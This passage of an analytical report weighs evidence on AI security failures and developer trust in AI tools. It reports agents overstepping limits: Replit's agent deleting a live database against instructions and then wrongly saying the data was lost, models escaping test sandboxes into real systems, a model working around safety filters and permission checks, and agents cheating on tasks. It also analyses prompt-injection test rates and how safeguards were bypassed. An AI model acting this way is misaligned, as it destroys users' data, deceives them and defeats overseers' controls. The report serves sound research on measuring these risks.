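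The first is hard to accept for software in general, because so many bulk reports remain unfixed and the fix times exclude them. It is more plausible for large vendors, which often find flaws in their own code and release fixes before outsiders learn of them.

The second explanation may not hold for long. In demonstrations, Mythos Preview has used public fixes to work out attacks on browsers within hours, and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 has done similar work on six versions of Firefox. Google's researchers think attackers may already be using models to study fixes this way. They describe a flaw that an AI agent from the company Hacktron found in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were using it within seven. But human attackers have moved that fast before, and no source has yet traced a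 measurable share of break-ins to AI.

### The PHP flaw that three parties found

An embargo, during which finders and maintainers keep a flaw secret, works well only if nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of secretly held flaws each year. At that rate, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular flaw within six weeks is under 1%.

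Lbath and colleagues cite a case in which an embargo failed to keep a flaw from attackers. In October 2026, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within six weeks. Attempts to exploit it began before the embargo ended, and Amazon detected some of them in MadPot, its network of decoy machines. The attackers may have found the flaw themselves or learned of it from someone who knew the secret.

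One case isn't enough to show that rediscovery has become common, because even the old rate would produce hundreds of rediscoveries among 100,000 flaws. Rediscovery is still likely to increase, since people who run similar models on the same popular code will tend to find the same flaws. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they found with a language model as public. This gives up the protection of an embargo, but an embargo offers little protection if several strangers already know about the bug.

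### Why more records can mean safer software

A flaw exists, and an attacker can find it, before anyone records it. Suppose a program has 1,000 hidden flaws and its developers add 50 new ones each year. If researchers find and fix 40 in a year, 1,010 remain, but if they find and fix 200, 850 remain. The second case produces five times as many records and leaves the program safer.

The benefit depends on how many new flaws developers add. Coding agents now produce a lot of code, much of it with flaws, so the program in the example might gain 300 new flaws a year instead of 50. It would then become less safe despite the 200 fixes. CVE records can't show whether software is getting safer, because they count only the flaws that people find.

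Users also have to install the fixes. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report finding that organisations fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025. For an organisation that doesn't update, a new record can increase the danger, because the published fix helps attackers work out where the flaw is.

FIRST found that software producers were putting more fixes into each release without releasing more often, so it expected the workload of people who install updates to stay steady even as records rose. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) advises maintainers to prepare for roughly double the work. As the title suggests, this advice assumed a much smaller total than the year has produced, so the load on maintainers is probably heavier than that.

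Some practitioners expect the surge to end once AI has searched the existing code, which assumes that flaws are sparse enough to run out. Earlier research is mixed. One study found no clear sign that flaws were running out in mature software, while another found that fewer flaws were discovered in the operating system OpenBSD after years of audits. The monthly total of recorded vulnerabilities was still rising in October 2026, and severe flaws more than ten years old were still turning up in the code whose age researchers could establish.

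## Failures of AI tools in use

Vulnerability records list the flaws people have found in AI tools, but not how often the tools fail in use. Reports of such failures tend to mix three kinds of event, each of which needs different evidence: researchers showing that an attack would work, criminals carrying one out, and a tool doing damage with no attacker involved.

| Event | Evidence it needs | Example |
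|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated weakness | A test that other people can repeat on the same version of the product | EchoLeak, which Aim Labs reported to Microsoft |
| Attack | Traces of an intruder on a real system, and proof that the AI tool played a part | The theft from Binance |
| Accident | Logs of what the tool did, what it was allowed to do and what the user had asked for | The database that Replit's agent deleted |

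A demonstration doesn't show that anyone was harmed. After an attack, the loss is usually easy to establish, but the victim's account may be the only evidence of the AI tool's role. After an accident, it is hard to rule out an intruder or a user who asked for the wrong thing.

### How often models follow injected instructions

Most published failure rates for agents come from prompt injection tests, which measure how often an agent obeys instructions hidden in the material it reads. Developers report the results in system cards, the testing documents they publish with a model. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 is unusually detailed. Each scenario in the table combines one job with one harmful outcome that the attacker tries to achieve.

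| Setting | Attacks | Attempts per scenario | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tool use and operating a computer (37 scenarios) | Fixed set from public contests | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| The same | The same | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
| Coding (40 scenarios) | Automated attacker that adapts | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
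| Coding (the same 40) | Stronger version of that attacker | 200 | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| Operating a computer (14 scenarios) | Automated attacker that adapts | 200 | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing (110 scenarios) | Attacks prepared against an older model | 10 | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | None |

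The safeguards are filters that inspect what the agent reads. In the browsing test, a second filter blocked dangerous actions. Anthropic's browsing product always keeps the first filter on, so the rate measured without safeguards does not apply to its users.

The rates for the same model run from 0.1% to 57% because they depend as much on the attackers as on the model. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, built both automated attackers and trained them on the same scenarios used in the test. Real attackers seldom know their target so well, and repeated attempts make them easier to catch, so the 57% is a stress-test result rather than a forecast. The 0.1% is probably too favourable, because a fixed set of old attacks can't include any designed for the new model.

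#### A safeguard that made injection easier

Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, resisted the first coding attacker much better than Fable 5.1. When Sonnet 5 reasoned before answering, 0.3% of attempts succeeded. Anthropic attributes most of the gap to another safeguard, a filter that passes Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when they look like dangerous hacking. The filter passed on 95% of the requests in this test that got a valid response, and Opus 4.8 was easier to fool.

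No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, or on the 2,826 it answered itself in the test with the stronger attacker. Those requests weren't a random sample. The filter had judged them harmless, so they may have carried weaker attacks. Customers get whichever model answers, so the overall attack success rate is the right one for them.

#### Other models and outside tests

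Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 in November, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its system card. The *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the small Haiku 5.5 was less resistant than the larger models in its family to Gray Swan's fixed set of attacks, mostly when it operated a computer through the screen.

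*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct prompt injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in outside content such as a web page. For an agent that reads email, the indirect failure rate of about 2.9% is the one that matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. The 2.9% can't be ranked against Anthropic's rates because the companies use different attacks and settings, as VentureBeat's comparison of four developers shows.

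The best outside evidence comes from a public contest that Gray Swan organised with the British and American government institutes for AI security. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 people attempted 272,000 attacks on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model withstood every attack. Some approaches worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against models from several companies.

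The contest is only partly independent. Its partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also lists further rounds up to August 2026. The organisers also give each developer the attacks that worked on its models. This should help later models resist those attacks, but it may also make them look safer against attacks in general than they are.

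Gray Swan also ran the fixed set of attacks on other companies' models. Within 15 attempts, the attacker succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant of these models, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the rest. Anthropic published this comparison, which favours its own models, but the gap is too wide for small differences in the set-up to explain. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already reached the top of the commonly used robustness tests, so OpenAI trained an automated attacker to find weaknesses those tests miss.

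### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100, and 99% in 500. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Measured results fall well short of what this formula predicts, as the table shows. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, those for Opus 4.6 from VentureBeat, and the rest from Anthropic's card. All of these tests ran with injection safeguards off, except possibly the one for Opus 4.5.

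| Model and setting | Success per attempt | Attempts | Measured chance of a success | Chance if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Fable 5, fixed set of attacks | 0.6% | 15 | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 77.5% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 0.18% | 200 | 7% | 30% |

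(The 63% for Opus 4.5 is a measurement, and its match with the 1% example is a coincidence.)

Successful attacks were concentrated in certain scenarios. In the coding test, nine of the 40 scenarios had no successful attacks in 200 attempts each. If every attempt had had the same 9.26% chance of success, the chance of all 200 failing in a given scenario would have been about four in a billion. In the computer test, all five successful attacks on Opus 5 came in a single scenario.

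The same average can therefore describe two very different situations. Suppose an agent does 100 kinds of job and attacks on it succeed 1% of the time on average. If every job carries that 1% risk, 100 attempts on each would succeed at least once on about 63 of them. If ten jobs carry a 10% risk and the other 90 carry none, the same number of attempts would almost certainly succeed on all ten and on none of the others. The owner of the second agent could make it much safer by removing those ten jobs, but only if someone has identified them.

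Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. People learn from failed attempts, so the hundredth may be much better than the first. One message can also reach many agents that run the same model. In Anthropic's example, an email is sent to a thousand inboxes, and if the attack works on one agent, it is likely to work on all of them. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a thousand attempts would compromise about ten inboxes, but a thousand copies of one email might compromise none or nearly all.

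Repetition also helps defenders, because a burst of similar attempts is easier to notice than a single one. None of the tests above accounts for the chance that an attacker gets caught.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from the browsing test. No attack succeeded in 1,100 attempts, but those attempts covered only 110 scenarios, and ten attempts on one scenario are much less informative than one attempt on each of ten scenarios. If the 110 scenarios are treated as the sample, an attacker might still succeed in nearly 3% of similar ones. The attacks also weren't designed against Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about the company's own alignment tests, stating that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

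### Accidents with no attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing it. Although he had told the agent to make no more changes, it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent then wrote that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it himself. He had posted the agent's messages as he worked, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the deletion and promised to keep test databases separate from live ones.

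The case is well documented because the user and the company agree on what happened. It shows that an agent with permission to delete a database can do so even if the user has told it not to. The agent's account of the damage was also wrong, so a user who believed it would have given up on data that still existed. One case can't show how often such agents destroy data.

AI developers have also had accidents while testing their models. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test, or while interacting with a test environment,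 and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

These models were doing hacking exercises, so the cases reveal little about how an office assistant would behave. They do show that serious failures can go unnoticed until somebody checks the logs. Similarly, an outside tester caught Fable 5.1 reading files outside its permitted area, looked further, and found that the earlier Fable 5 had used the same security hole.

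Controlled tests can measure how often some misbehaviour of this kind occurs. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks with no attacker present. In its tests, Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios. Most cheating does far less harm than deleting a database, but it comes from the same tendency to finish a job by means the user didn't allow.

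### Attacks on AI tools

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the largest known theft involving an AI tool. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*. According to Binance's own investigation, which Futurism reported in November, the hackers' months of preparation included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

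The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element, and that the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the case shows that a company's own AI tool can be part of a very large theft, but not that the theft would have failed without it. "Hijacking" could mean that the tool followed injected instructions or that the thieves took over an account that controlled it, and only the first would be a failure of the model.

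CISA's KEV catalogue offers more systematic evidence of attacks, but CISA also counts attempts on decoy servers. Sysdig had seen such attempts when CISA added the Langflow flaw, so the listing shows that attackers were trying to exploit the flaw, not that any company lost data.

The Langflow flaw was a long-familiar type of mistake, though the product was of a new type, and attackers could exploit it without fooling a model. A prompt injection test would not have found it, and a model that resisted every injection would not have prevented it. Expel's exploitation figure for AI-tool flaws, 4.2%, is higher than VulnCheck's 1.4% for all flaws, but Expel used a broader definition, so the comparison doesn't show that attackers prefer AI tools.

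### What incident counts can show

Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted 233 new incidents in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The database covers every kind of harm, including faked images and dangerous advice from chatbots, so the increase doesn't show a trend in security failures. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news articles, and its counts depend even more directly on what journalists choose to cover.

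Changes in press attention can by themselves produce a trend in reported failures. If AI tools cause 1,000 security failures a year and journalists report 5% of them, the count is 50. If the subject becomes fashionable and they report 10% the next year, the count doubles even though the number of failures hasn't changed. The count can also fall when a type of failure becomes too common to be news.

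The events of July 2026 are a small example of how the number of known incidents depends on who searches for them. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI's disclosure had made the subject urgent, and it added three past incidents to the known total. It encouraged other developers to do the same. If they do, the count for 2026 will partly reflect how many developers searched.

### Why deployed systems have almost no failure rate

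Incident registers record some failures but not how many times the tools were used, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from them. Operators know the number of uses but usually don't publish it, and they don't learn of every failure either, because a customer may not notice a leak or may choose not to report it. In one publicly reported case, Replit's agent deleted a database. That could be one accident in a thousand sessions or one in ten million, and the advice to a prospective user would be quite different in each case.

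Anthropic comes closest to publishing both numbers on agent behavior. When it monitored Fable 5.1 inside the company, it found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, or occasionally started other agents with the checks switched off. Anthropic says the model was trying to finish the user's task each time.

That is under one response in 10,000, but an agent may produce hundreds of responses in a single job. If the rate were exactly 0.01% and responses were independent, a job of 200 responses would have about a 2% chance of at least one such event. The actual chance could be far lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and the events may cluster in a few difficult jobs. The 0.01% figure includes only events that monitoring caught in use by Anthropic's staff, not its customers.

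Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 launched, also said that the safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. This rate is easy to misread because it counts interventions, including some on harmless requests, and leaves out sessions in which an attack got past the safeguards.

Microsoft's 80% precision for its Security Copilot agent and OpenAI's 0.53% rollback rate for software fixes also come from real use, but they measure only the quality of work that somebody later judged. No operator appears to have published how many times customers used an agent in a year and in how many of those uses the agent leaked data, destroyed something or followed an attacker's instructions.

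## How far people trust these tools, compared with how often they fail

Operators of AI tools publish almost no failure rates, so people who use the tools at work have to judge for themselves how far to trust them. Stack Overflow (2025), a question-and-answer website for programmers, found in its yearly survey of software developers that 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to. Only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, and 46% distrusted it.

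Subtracting one of these trust scores from a failure rate would be a mistake, because a trust score is a share of people and a failure rate is a share of outputs. Even if everyone knew that a tool was right 70% of the time, some would call it trustworthy and others would not, so its trust score could be almost anything.

### Well-placed trust

People's trust in a tool is well placed if they accept its output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Neither stated trust (what they say about the tool) nor reliance (how they act on its output) shows whether their trust is well placed.

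Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions, 80 of them right, and two developers each accept 80.

| | Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Developer who accepts at random | 64 | 16 |
| Developer who checks well | 76 | 4 |

Both developers accept 80% of the suggestions, which matches the tool's accuracy, but one lets in four times as many mistakes as the other. Researchers therefore need to know which suggestions were wrong to measure whether trust is well placed. Surveys and records of how much code people accept don't provide this information.

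### Why people use tools they distrust

A developer can reasonably distrust an assistant and still use it heavily. Suppose a function takes 30 minutes to write by hand, while asking an assistant and checking its answer takes 10. If the answer is wrong 40% of the time and the developer then writes the function by hand, the average time is 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 22 minutes. With these times, the assistant saves time as long as it is right more than a third of the time.

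That calculation holds only if the check catches the wrong answers. A security flaw that the check misses takes none of the developer's time that day, so the tool can seem worth using even if its code is unsafe.

Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. They mainly use AI to write code in areas they know (67%) and to debug (61%). Only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems.

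The same combination of use and distrust appears in specialised work. In a 2025 survey by Solidity, the project behind a programming language for blockchain applications, 88% of respondents used AI tools at least monthly and 45% distrusted the output.

### Stack Overflow's figures from 2024 to 2026

Trust in AI's accuracy in 2025 is reported as either 33% or 29%. The 33% combines the 3.1% who highly trusted it and the 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that trust fell from 40% to 29%. The 29% apparently leaves out the people who trusted AI most, because both of those figures closely match the "somewhat trust" answers alone, which were 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025.

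On the fuller measure, trust fell from 43% to 33% in a year, and distrust rose from about 31% to 46%. But the trust question seems to have gone to different groups in the two surveys. In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 37,302 people answered it, almost exactly the number who used AI tools. In 2025, 33,244 people answered it, nearly everyone who had answered the question about use, and about 21.5% of those people did not use AI. Non-users probably trust AI less, so including them would lower the trust figure even if no user had changed their mind.

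The last column below shows how users alone would have answered in 2025 if every non-user had distrusted AI.

| | 2024 | 2025, all answers | 2025, users only, on that assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 43.0% | 32.7% | 41.7% |
| Neither | 26.6% | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| Distrust | 30.4% | 45.7% | 30.8% |

On this extreme assumption, the change almost disappears. If 10% of non-users trusted AI and 70% distrusted it, users' trust would have fallen to 39% and their distrust would have risen to 39%. Some real loss of trust is therefore likely, but it was probably smaller than reported in the headlines. Stack Overflow publishes each person's answers, so a researcher could check this by comparing users only with other users.

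Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) offers a different explanation, that the 2025 survey introduced a neutral option. This can't be right for the trust question, because the 2024 results already include one.

#### The new question in 2026

The 2026 survey asked when people trust AI output instead of how much they trust its accuracy. Stack Overflow (2026) received 14,304 answers.

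| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that trust in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to over 87% in 2026, counting every answer that includes some trust. The 31% matches neither of the figures published for 2025, and most of the rise comes from the survey's new wording. Someone who somewhat distrusted AI in 2025 could truthfully say in 2026 that they trust output they can easily verify.

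Non-users also seem to be mostly missing again. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) reports that 83% of respondents use at least one AI tool, so 17% use none, but hardly anyone chose the answer for non-users. The 2026 results help describe how people limit their trust, but they are nearly useless for measuring a trend.

#### Who answers

The 2025 survey collected 49,009 responses between 29 May and 23 June, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), and the 2026 survey collected 30,903. With 14,304 answers to the trust question, the margin of error from random sampling would be under one percentage point.

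However, the sample isn't random. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains that people choose to take part and that Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Developers who have replaced the website with a chatbot are less likely to see the invitation, so the survey may understate trust. It could also miss people who avoid AI and don't want to answer questions about it. A larger sample would not remove either bias.

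### A survey with the opposite trend

Google's DORA research programme, which studies how technology teams work, found that distrust of AI fell between 2024 and 2025. In Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 24% of respondents trusted AI a lot or a great deal, and 30% trusted it a little or not at all. The share with little or no trust had been 39.2% a year earlier, according to TechTarget (2025).

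TechTarget also reports that the share with at least some trust fell from 87.9% in 2024 to 70%, but the 87.9% must include some of the 39.2% who had little or no trust that year, because the two figures add up to 127%. If the 39.2% are excluded, the 2024 figure is 60.8%, and trust rose by about nine points.

DORA's respondents are a broader group than Stack Overflow's. DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report*. Crouse (2025) notes in *Google DORA Research* that they include product managers, testers and security staff. The share using AI also rose from 76% to 90%, and a survey with more AI users will tend to show more trust. The pooled results don't show whether security staff trust AI more or less than their colleagues, and neither survey covers the general public.

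### How much people rely on the output

The most direct survey evidence on whether developers check AI-generated code comes from Sonar (2026), a company that sells code-checking tools. It surveyed over 1,100 professional developers, who estimated that AI accounts for 42% of the code they commit. Only 48% said they always verify AI-generated code before committing it.

The other 52% may still be careful, since someone who checks 99 changes out of 100 doesn't "always" check. "Verify" could mean reading every line or just running the program, and people may overstate how careful they are. Sonar also has a commercial interest in the finding that developers check too little. In the survey of 116 people described earlier, only a quarter said they thoroughly read all AI-written code before running it.

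The amount of output people keep is a weaker measure of reliance. Vukovic and colleagues surveyed 57 staff at a technology company in May 2025. Of these, 48 kept code that an assistant had generated, and many of them kept between a quarter and half of it. They evidently rejected or rewrote much of the output, but the figures don't show whether they read what they kept. Even a tool's logs could record only how quickly a developer accepted a suggestion, and a slow acceptance might mean either careful reading or time away from the screen.

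Few people say they leave agents alone for long. In a smaller Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 respondents in April 2026, 59% used agents at work, up from 31% in 2025. Only 6% mostly let agents work for long periods without intervening, while another 15% often let them work autonomously but watched closely and sometimes stopped them (Stack Overflow, 2026). Salivio (2026) reports in *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* that 82% worried about the accuracy and security of agents.

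Companies appear more willing to do without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August 2026, 56% either let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone or were preparing to do so within a year, down from 75% in July.

A 19-point fall in one month more likely reflects a different group of respondents than a sudden change of policy. The 56% figure also includes companies that only plan to work this way, so the share that already do could be much lower. Some companies may allow this only for changes that are easy to reverse.

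### Trust and failure rates side by side

The table gives the closest available figure for trust or reliance for each kind of work. The failure rates come from the tests and field results described earlier.

| Task | Trust or reliance | Measured failure | Do people, tools and tasks match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code at work | 48% always verify AI code before committing it (Sonar, 2026) | 72% of Claude Fable 5's working code was vulnerable on the Last Secure Code Benchmark | No. The survey covers many tools and ordinary work, while the benchmark uses difficult cases and no human reviewers |
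| Writing security code with Copilot | Developers believed 70% of their solutions were secure | None of the 44 solutions was fully secure | Yes, but the belief is about the finished code, not about Copilot |
| Finding flaws | curl's maintainers assessed all 45 reports from Anthropic's scanner | 9% described no real bug, and 89% described no vulnerability | Yes, but for a single project |
| Handling alerts | 24% trust AI a lot or a great deal (DORA, 2025) | GPT-4.1 missed 40.4% of attack alerts in one set-up | No. DORA combines many jobs, and its question is not about alerts |
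| Acting on untrusted data | 6% mostly let agents run for long periods without intervening (April 2026) | 3.2% of injection attempts succeeded in a public contest | No. The survey doesn't show what the agents read, and the contest counts only deliberate attacks |

Only two of the five rows support a real comparison. The three unmatched rows are easy to misread. The first, for example, doesn't show that half of all developers release mostly vulnerable code, because the benchmark consists of difficult cases and developers who sometimes skip a check may do so only for harmless changes.

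The curl row is a good example of well-placed reliance. The maintainers know the code extremely well and treated each report as a lead. Few organisations can spare that much expertise for every AI output.

### Whether people trust AI tools too much

The best evidence of misplaced confidence comes from the experiments. Developers were overconfident about their code with or without an assistant, and people using Gemini trusted their own solutions more than they trusted Gemini. People seem to err less by trusting the tool than by assuming their own checks have caught its errors.

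The surveys offer little evidence that developers trust AI blindly. In 2026, only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions. In 2025, 62% said they would still want to ask a person about ethical or security concerns with code, even if AI could do most coding.

People can also trust a tool too little. For example, a maintainer might still dismiss every AI report even though most are now accurate. Surveys can't show how common undue distrust is, because they don't test whether the output people distrust is wrong.

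Developers are wary of AI in general, but many overestimate how secure a particular piece of code is once it works, so saying that they overtrust AI is too broad.

### Whether failures have reduced trust

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 66% of respondents had met AI solutions that were almost right, and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code took more time. Stack Overflow blames these frustrations for the fall in trust, which is plausible. But it first asked about frustrations that year, so the survey results don't show whether they had become more common, and it didn't ask respondents why their trust had changed.

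Other answers suggest that users' experience changed only modestly. Among people who rated how well AI handles complex tasks, about 36% in both 2024 and 2025 said it did well. The share who said it did badly rose from 43% to 48%, but part of that increase may come from non-users.

The reported fall in favourable views, from 72% to 60%, has the same problem as the trust figures. The 2024 question apparently went only to people who used AI or planned to. If none of the 2025 respondents who had ruled out AI viewed it favourably, then about 71% of the rest did, and the fall almost disappears.

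People who use AI more also tend to distrust it less, although they must see more of its failures. In 2026, 71% of daily users viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users named distrust of the results as a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. This difference may arise because people learn where the tools work well, or because those who have bad experiences use them less.

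Erin Yepis, an analyst at Stack Overflow, told LeadDev that the fall in trust probably had several causes. One was that people who already know how to do a task gain little from AI and quickly notice when it does badly. She also said trust was becoming more realistic. A fall in trust could be an improvement, but only if people's expectations had moved closer to the tools' real performance, which the survey didn't measure.

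Security failures are an especially doubtful cause of the loss of trust. The survey's respondents were frustrated by code that visibly doesn't work or takes longer to fix. Most security flaws cause neither problem until an attacker exploits them, so a tool could become less secure without losing users' trust.

### Whether distrust leads to checking

In the 2026 answers, 48% of developers said they trust AI when they can easily verify its output, which suggests that many link trust to verification. In Perry's experiment, participants who trusted the AI less tended to write safer code, but the experiment did not show that one caused the other.

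The connection between how much developers trust AI-generated code and whether they check it can be weak. In Sonar's survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust such code, and 52% did not always verify it. At least 48% must therefore belong to both groups, so at least half of those who did not fully trust the code sometimes committed it unchecked.

"Not fully trusting" is a weak claim, since a sensible person might say the same about a colleague's code. The survey would be more informative if it compared how often people with high and low trust check their code.

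Developers who distrust AI code don't always check it, probably in part because checking takes effort. In the same survey, 38% said that AI code takes more effort to review than code from human colleagues. As the amount of AI-written code grows, a developer may become more suspicious of it and still check a smaller share.

People who distrust these tools also don't necessarily know what to look for. Few of the developers in Mousavi's experiment asked Copilot about security, even though they knew it mattered. Stack Overflow found in 2026 that 93% of respondents considered it at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources. Citations help people check facts, but they can't show that new code resists attacks.

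Researchers could test whether distrust leads to useful checking by telling a random half of a group of developers how often an assistant's code had failed security tests, then giving everyone the same tasks. If it does, the informed half should catch more flaws in the assistant's code without rejecting more of the code that is sound.
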